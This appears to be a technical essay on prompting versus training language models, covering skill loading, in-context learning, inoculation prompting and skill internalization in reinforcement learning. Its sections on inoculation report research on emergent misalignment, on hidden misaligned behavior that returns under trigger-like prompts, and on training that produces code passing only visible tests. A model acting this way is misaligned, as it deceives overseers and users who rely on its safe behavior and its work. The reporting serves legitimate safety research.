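Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, on a growing divide between companies. Voss says a few, such as the programming-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever. They have specialist teams and their own GPU clusters, and they continuously use reinforcement learning on their own products. Most other companies now improve the harness, the layer of prompts, tools and tests around a model.

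The break-even calculation would predict this division, because heavily used products recover the cost of training sooner. The division could also reflect differences in expertise, as few businesses employ people who know how to train a model well. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing skills and testing agents, so the company benefits if businesses put their effort into the harness.

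The leading laboratories also train models to work with their own harnesses, which can make the models harder to adapt to other harnesses, according to *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026). The evidence is slight and comes mainly from one programmer's struggle to get particular behaviors in Pi, an open-source harness. If the claim is correct, developers are training in behaviors that serve their own products while operators lose the means to do the same.

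Expecting better models also discourages training. madiator's *Finetuning is so back* describes managers canceling fine-tuning projects because they expect the leading models to improve and, like Ji, worry that a better one will soon make their work obsolete. Cheap tokens make waiting easier, but managers could make the same decision even if tokens were expensive.

Higher prices also seem to revive interest in training. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (September 2026) responds to users who were considering fine-tuning because AI was getting expensive, they wanted more privacy, and closed models disappear when newer ones replace them. The article argues that fine-tuning takes more engineering and would probably cost more than the alternatives, with exceptions such as very high volumes. The users' first reason fits the hypothesis's prediction that people look again at training when prompting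 costs more, though these users were only considering it.

Fine-tuning of small models may be following a different trend. *When to fine tune and when not to*, an undated letter based on work with several companies, reports that it had been growing for half a year, although many of the teams could probably have gotten good results from prompts. No public survey appears to measure how many businesses fine-tune, and OpenAI's early figures cover only one provider, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning is declining overall or moving from closed models to open ones.

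### Skills that agents seldom load

Some operators train because prompting does not work well enough. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, another forum thread, a user who creates fictional characters says they had to fine-tune GPT-4.1 because a prompt and retrieved documents could not keep a character's personality consistent. This is one person's experience with an older model, but cheaper tokens would not have solved the problem.

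A prompt can also fail because it never reaches the model. Agents usually load a skill only when they need it, which saves tokens but depends on someone or something deciding to load it. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,352,057 records of agents working on real users' tasks. An agent successfully loaded a skill and then took at least one further action in only 108,514 of them (3.2%).

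The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, wanted to train generally useful skills into the weights so that every user would benefit from them. They were concerned with the availability of skills, not the price of tokens. However, the 3.2% figure doesn't measure how often agents lacked a skill they needed, because the total includes tasks that no skill would have helped with.

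The researchers built their training data from 44,960 of the records in which an agent had used a skill. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the quality of the work and how widely each skill could be reused. When the work was good and the skill reusable, the researchers deleted the request for the skill, its text and any remarks about loading it, but kept the agent's later actions. This left 10,037 edited records, and they later excluded some for length. A model trained on the rest learns to carry out a skill's procedure without first asking for instructions.

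Some skills still have to stay outside the weights. The furniture shop might have a skill for looking up orders in its own database, and a model trained for many businesses could not know how that database works. Liu, Ai and colleagues therefore added one unedited record of such skills for every four edited records.

Two models attempted 348 tasks with the relevant general skill withheld, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the results from 1 to 5. A separate test of 228 tasks measured how often the models asked for a specialized skill they needed.

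| Model | Training records | Change in score without the general skill | Requests for a needed specialized skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Edited only | +54.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Edited and unedited | +42.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | – | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Edited only | +16.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Edited and unedited | +7.3% | 65.8% |

Training only on edited records improved performance on general tasks but nearly stopped the larger model from asking for specialized skills. Mixing in unedited records restored those requests but reduced the larger model's improvement by more than half. Using twice as many edited records and no unedited ones raised the larger model's gain to 24.8%. Training some behaviors into a model may therefore make it worse at using the prompts it still needs.

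The experiment compares a trained model with one that has no access to the skill's text, so it does not show that training works better than loading the skill. The smaller model, trained only on edited records, beat the original model in 82.2% of comparisons on skills that never appeared in its training data, compared with 82.8% overall, so it may have learned to carry out tasks sensibly more than it learned any particular skill.

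Editing the records made a difference. When the researchers trained on the same records without removing the skills, the smaller model gained only 16.4% and the larger one got 11.7% worse. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, since these models kept requesting skills that the researchers had withheld. The researchers also trained each version only once and gave the agents recorded tool results instead of having them act in a live system.

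Reliability best explains why Liu, Ai and colleagues chose training, but a developer could also make agents load skills more often. Anthropic tries this in its November prompt for Opus 4.7. When a task involves creating, editing or analyzing a file, Claude must read the relevant skill before doing anything else, including looking at the user's file.

An even simpler solution is to put the most useful skills in every request, so that no agent has to decide whether to load them. Twenty skills of 2,000 tokens each would add 32 cents to a request on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching, but only 0.8 cents with it. They would also take up 40,000 tokens of context and give the model many more instructions to miss or misapply, which Taylor found happening with just one skill. If the model followed them all reliably, though, cheap prompting would remove much of the reliability argument for training as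 well as the financial one.

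## What weights learn when a prompt already produces the behavior

Cheap prompting can discourage a developer from training a behavior into the weights, but a developer that does train can still leave the behavior in the prompt by accident. If the prompt is present during training and already produces the behavior, the weights have little left to learn, regardless of token prices.

Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes a model on its best past answers, and every training example still begins with the 4,000 tokens of instructions. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, the correction to that token's score is proportional to:

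1 − p

In an answer about the returns period, the correct token might be "30". Without the instructions, the model might give it a probability of 5%, so the correction is 0.95. With the instructions, the probability might be 98% and the correction only 0.02, almost 50 times smaller. After training, the model would still give the right period with the instructions, but it might not without them.

Context distillation avoids this problem by giving the prompt only to the teacher. In other kinds of training, the model often has the prompt while it learns.

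### Models that could copy or memorize

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan trained small transformers on tasks the models could solve either by using examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by storing the answer in their weights during training (in-weight learning). The researchers varied how long the right answer stayed the same (environmental stability) and how accurately the prompt indicated it (cue reliability). Biologists expect fixed traits to do well in stable environments, and plasticity, the ability to adjust to current conditions, to do well in changing environments with reliable cues.

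One task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two characters with their labels, and the model had to label a third image. One of the two examples always showed the same character as the third image, so the model could either copy that example's label or recall the label from earlier training. The labels in the prompt were right between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the run. The environments ranged from the least stable, where every character got a new random label at each training step, to the most stable, where the labels never changed.

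In the other task, the model received ten points on a sine wave and predicted the wave's height at another position. Adding noise to the points made the prompt less reliable, and changing the wave between training steps made the environment less stable.

After 50,000 training steps, the researchers tested which source each model relied on by giving it prompts that contradicted its training. If a character's label was 1 in training but 0 in the prompt, an answer of 0 meant that the model was following the prompt. They measured the model's error against both answers and combined the results into a preference score:

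S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the error measured against the prompt's answer, and E_weights is the error measured against the answer from training. If E_context is 0.2 and E_weights is 1.8, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

The results mostly matched the biological prediction. As the environment approached complete stability, models switched sharply to relying on their weights. In changing environments, they followed the prompt if it was reliable.

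Omniglot was the exception. When the labels in the prompt were always right, the model kept copying them even if they never changed during training. In biology, plasticity should decline in such an environment because maintaining it uses resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to use the prompt, or that 1,623 labels may be too hard to memorize.

A short calculation supports the idea that memorizing had little to offer. If the prompt's label is right with probability ρ, the lowest average loss that a model can reach by copying is:

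H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The lowest loss a model can reach by copying the prompt is 0.69 when the prompt is right half the time, 0.20 at 95%, 0.06 at 99% and zero at 100%. If the labels never change, a model that has memorized them can reach zero in every case. These figures are therefore also the most that memorizing could reduce the loss of a model that already copies as well as possible. When the prompt is always right, memorizing can't reduce that model's loss any further, just as an innate behavior has no advantage over a learned one when learning takes no time or effort and always succeeds.

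The shop's instructions are also a nearly perfect cue to a policy that rarely changes. However, these models were tiny, and the score shows only whether a model follows the prompt or its weights when the two disagree. A model might have memorized the labels and still followed the prompt. Removing the matching example from the prompt would have shown how much the model had memorized.

### Why reliance on the prompt fades

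A model can rely on its prompt early in training and stop doing so later. Singh and colleagues reported this fading of in-context learning in 2023, and Ku and colleagues saw it in Omniglot when the labels never changed. With sine waves in a moderately stable environment, the model instead relied on its weights first and learned to use the prompt later.

Their explanation is that a model starts with whichever method is quicker to learn, then moves to the one that works better in the long run. In Omniglot, copying only requires matching two images, while memorizing requires storing 1,623 labels. With sine waves, a single typical wave is easy to store, but fitting a new wave to ten points is a complicated calculation.

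To check this, the researchers trained models in environments that strongly favored either in-context or in-weight learning and added up the loss over the whole run. In-context learning had the lower total for Omniglot, and in-weight learning did for sine waves.

They then made memorizing easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. On average, it takes about 12,900 random draws to see all 1,623 characters, but only about 520 to see all 100. The prompt was right 95% of the time, and the labels were almost stable. With 1,623 characters, the model relied more on the prompt throughout. With 100, it first relied more on its weights, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt.

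Even in this stable environment, each label had a 0.05% chance of changing at every step, so it changed about 25 times on average during training. Memorized labels kept going out of date, which may have eventually made the prompt the better source and led to the later switch.

Ku and colleagues cite Nguyen and Reddy (2024) and Singh and colleagues (2025), who also link fading to how quickly a model acquires each method. If this is right, an easy-to-use prompt may delay in-weight learning rather than prevent it when the task is stable and the model still makes some mistakes with the prompt. Those mistakes would keep training the answer into the weights, much as the disadvantage of having to learn a trait drives its genetic assimilation.

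Ku and colleagues compare transformers with evolution only in how each adapts to predictable and unpredictable conditions, and do not claim that the underlying mechanisms match. They leave open whether early in-context learning helps a model store a difficult answer later, which would resemble the Baldwin effect.

### Fine-tuning on Spanish answers in capital letters

Developers can also use this form of hiding on purpose to keep an unwanted behavior out of the weights. Two teams tested the idea independently and published their results in October 2025. Both called it inoculation prompting, a name suggested by Daniel Tan of one of the teams.

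Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to grade-school math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, it learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every example. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

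The method also worked when only some of the examples contained the unwanted habit. After training on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish training examples, the model consistently answered in French.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to a drop in optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the weights to change. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words likely, so training on Spanish answers changes the weights little. Capitals are still unlikely, so training has to change the weights to produce them.

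The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, expressed the same idea as a formula:

change in the trait without the prompt = k × (T_data − T_prompted)

T_data is how strongly the model would show the trait if it matched the training data perfectly. T_prompted is how strongly the prompted model shows the trait before training. k is the share of the change that carries over to requests without the prompt.

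If every training answer is in Spanish and the instruction already makes the untrained model use Spanish 95% of the time, only 5 percentage points remain to be learned. With k at 0.8, training raises the model's use of Spanish without the instruction by 4 points. If the untrained model never used Spanish, even with the instruction, the rise would be 80 points.

Wichers and colleagues measured k for 32 combinations of traits, training data and prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini. k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower when the change was large. In one test, they trained the model on answers that were playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brevity. The model learned almost as much playfulness as it did without the prompt, and almost no brevity.

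In another test, researchers tried to train a model to be empathetic while using a prompt to keep it from learning to be playful. The prompt kept it from learning either trait. Playful answers also tended to be empathetic, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy the weights were meant to learn.

The formula differs from the gain function because fine-tuning has no competing genotypes. The effect of fine-tuning depends on the gap between the model's current behavior and the training data, so a prompt that closes part of that gap reduces what the weights learn, even if it would have helped every other model equally.

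### Evidence for the drop in pressure

If the explanation is right, only prompts that make the unwanted behavior more likely should work. Tan and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may start giving dangerous medical advice.

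Two prompts greatly reduced this effect. One described the model as malicious, and the other mentioned subtle errors in its code. A similarly worded prompt that mentioned code but not errors did not help, nor did a meaningless string of characters.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed what a prompt meant to a small Qwen model by training it to speak Spanish when told that it was Bob and to use capitals when told that it was Alice. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Prompting with "You are Bob" during this fine-tuning blocked the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it had not worked before the model learned the association. The result was only partly consistent, because "You are Alice" blocked the learning of capitals less effectively than a direct instruction.

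Wichers and colleagues compared many prompts in several settings. They measured how strongly each prompt produced the unwanted behavior before training and how well it kept that behavior out of the weights. The table shows the correlations between the two measures, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
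| Writing hostile replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers in math | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |

A fifth case does not fit the formula. Prompts that asked the Qwen 2 base model for code that passed only the visible test reduced how much it learned to write such code. By the formula, they should have had no effect, because none of the prompts made the model write such code before training. With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example showed the unwanted behavior.

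The researchers think the prompts failed to produce the behavior at first because this model had not been trained to follow instructions. It may have learned to follow the prompt early in fine-tuning, and the prompt could then account for the behavior in the remaining examples.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. In the math experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Three prompts made the untrained model very agreeable but did little to block the habit during training. The formula is therefore a useful approximation, but it cannot reliably predict what a particular prompt will do.

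It can also be hard to write a prompt that produces the unwanted behavior at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests adapters as an alternative to prompts, reports that several prompts often failed to make models give bad advice, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt, and the most effective told the model to play a villainous advisor.

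### Behavior that comes back

Inoculation does not completely keep a behavior out of the weights. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers in rare cases. Some system prompts produced these answers more often, including a short prompt about writing code that was absent from training. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that inoculation may become less effective as training continues. They suspect that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt.

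Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied what triggers the hidden behavior. They trained models with inoculation prompts on three datasets. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again or harmless prompts with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Training the models on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These results matter in practice because, as the researchers note, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

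A behavior can become tied to a cue even if nobody adds a prompt to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 25% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as code. Training had put the misaligned behavior into the weights, but it appeared mainly in situations that resembled the insecure examples.

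*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later reported similar triggers when an invented token served as the inoculation prompt at an earlier stage of training. After this training, prompts containing the token made misalignment more common, often even when they negated the original instruction.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring a behavior back if it puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similarity in internal state predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is a correlation across two sizes of Qwen2.5 model and two behaviors, so it does not show that the internal state causes the return.

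Using the prompt more selectively may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the inoculation prompt on some training examples and gave the others a neutral one. On average across six experiments, the models retained more of the wanted behavior and showed less of the unwanted one than when every example had the inoculation prompt. There were exceptions, such as a model trained on harmful financial advice, which showed less of both behaviors.

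These results also differ from the hiding effect in evolution, where learning hides a useful gene from selection and only slows its spread. If a prompt is present during fine-tuning, the weights can instead learn a link between the prompt and the behavior. This is closer to what happened to Mery and Kawecki's flies, which evolved a better ability to learn.

If the shop fine-tuned a model with its instructions still in the prompt, the model might therefore follow those instructions more reliably but still need them. The shop could get fewer mistakes, but it would still send as many tokens.

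### Skills that stay in the prompt during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times instead of copying a correct answer. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt this much credit:

credit = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The model becomes more likely to repeat attempts with positive credit and less likely to repeat those with negative credit. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that task.

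A prompt can therefore either help or hinder learning. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If the model succeeds 1% of the time, this chance is 7.7%. A prompt that raises the success rate to 50% raises the chance to more than 99%, so nearly every task teaches the model something. If a better prompt raises the success rate to 99%, the chance falls back to 7.7%. Learning had the same two effects in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where it made some incomplete genotypes fitter than others but left little selection pressure to set the last open gene correctly.

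Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, tried to get the early benefit without the later loss by gradually withdrawing prompts during training. Their models learned several tasks, including ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. The prompt initially contained six files of skills, such as advice to search each place once before returning to any. It could contain at most three files in the second stage and none in the third.

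Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model with and without the skills on tasks matched to each file. They removed files that did not help, then kept the most helpful ones up to the limit. At first, the skills made little difference because the model could not use them well. They helped more as training progressed, then less as the model learned to do the tasks without them.

The table shows how a model with 3 billion parameters performed on ALFWorld after training with different schedules.

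| Skill files allowed in each stage | Success with skills | Success without skills |
|---|---|---|
| 6, then 3, then 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 6 throughout | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| None throughout | Not reported | 78.9% |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, then 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% |

The first two models succeeded almost equally often with skills, but without them, the model from the gradual schedule succeeded 21% more often. A developer that tested both only with skills would have had almost no reason to prefer the gradual schedule's model. The gain function falls here too, because skills multiplied the weaker model's success rate by 1.18 and the stronger model's by 0.98.

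A model trained with the skills throughout also scored 6.3 percentage points lower when tested without them than a model trained without them. Training with skills still taught the model something, since an untrained model with no skills completed only 17.6% of tasks. But some of what it learned worked only with the skills present. On tasks that involved heating an object, its success rate fell from 95.2% with skills to 25.8% without them.

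Withdrawing a prompt gradually is not enough by itself. The five-stage schedule also ended with no skills and reduced them in smaller steps, yet it produced a worse model than training without skills. The choice of skills mattered too. When Lu and colleagues followed the 6, 3, 0 schedule but chose the skill files at random, success without skills was only 62.9%.

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on prompts in a later experiment on WebShop, a simulated online store. An agent wrote skills based on its own successful attempts, then practiced both with and without them. After this stage, it completed 80.5% of tasks with the skills and 71.9% without them. Ordinary reinforcement learning with no skills reached 72.8%, so the skills improved the agent's performance only when they were in the prompt.

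### Separating prompted success from unprompted success

If every attempt in a group uses the same skill, the reward cannot show which successes depended on it. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "internalization blindness". SKILL0 compares performance with and without skills, but only to decide which skills to withdraw. It still credits each attempt based on whether it succeeded, even if it would have succeeded without the skills.

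SKILLC builds this comparison into training. For each kind of task that still has an active skill, the model makes some attempts with the skill and some without it. Each attempt's credit has two parts. The first compares the attempt with all the others. The second compares it only with attempts made under the same condition, then subtracts a correction, C, if the attempt was made with the skill, or adds C if it was made without it. C grows with the gap between the average rewards with and without the skill.

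Suppose a model succeeds in all four attempts with a skill and in one of four without it. If each success earns a reward of 1, the gap is 0.75. In the table, C is also 0.75 and the second part has a weight of 0.4, as in the experiments. For simplicity, the table compares these eight attempts only with one another.

| Attempt | Credit from one shared comparison | Credit in SKILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the skill | 0.77 | 0.47 |
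| Success without the skill | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| Failure without the skill | −1.29 | −1.22 |

When prompted and unprompted attempts share one comparison, a success gets the same credit either way. SKILLC gives an unprompted success almost four times as much credit as a prompted one, so training more strongly reinforces whatever the model did to succeed without the prompt.

The correction penalizes the model for depending on the prompt, like the half-point penalty for learning in Mayley's simulation. Mayley's penalty was fixed, but C shrinks to zero as the skill stops making a difference. The attempts without a skill serve the same purpose as Waddington's unheated flies.

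If the reward depends only on success, prompted and unprompted successes earn the same reward, even when the prompt's tokens are expensive. This holds unless a developer adjusts the reward for token prices or removes the prompt.

Lin and colleagues tested SKILLC and SKILL0 on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows success rates without skills.

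| Household task | SKILL0 | SKILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere (Pick) | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Examine an object under a lamp (Look) | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Clean an object and put it away | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Heat an object and put it away | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Cool an object and put it away | 88.9% | 100.0% |
| Put two objects somewhere (Pick2) | 55.5% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 85.9% | 90.6% |

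SKILLC did much better on most of the harder tasks but worse on Pick and Look. The SKILLC paper attributes the decline on Pick to a weak training signal. When a model nearly always succeeds both with and without a skill, comparing the two gives little information, and SKILLC may withdraw the skill too early. The comparison therefore works best when the skill still makes a large difference to the model's success.

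Other tests support the value of the comparison. SKILLC's overall success rate fell from 90.6% to 87.3% without paired attempts, and to 88.4% when the researchers kept the pairs but judged all attempts against a shared average. The extra attempts made each training step 21% to 26% slower than in ordinary GRPO without skills.

SKILLC's advantage over SKILL0 is less certain. Lu and colleagues reported 89.8% on ALFWorld for their own 7-billion-parameter version of SKILL0, which reads its history and skills as images. SKILLC's lead over that figure is less than one percentage point, though the two papers used different models and setups. The papers also give different accounts of how SKILL0 works. In Lu and colleagues' training runs, performance without skills gradually caught up with performance with them, whereas in Lin and colleagues' runs a large gap remained until the schedule removed the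 skills.

Skills may not have been necessary to reach these scores. GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives credit for individual steps as well as whole attempts, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld, slightly more than SKILLC, without using skills at any point. SIRI, which He and colleagues built on GiGPO, provides better evidence that internalized skills can improve on strong ordinary training. Its final stage trained the agent to repeat useful actions from attempts that used skills, but with those skills removed from its prompt. This raised success without skills from GiGPO's 90.8% to 93.0% on ALFWorld, and from 72.8% to 81.3% on WebShop.
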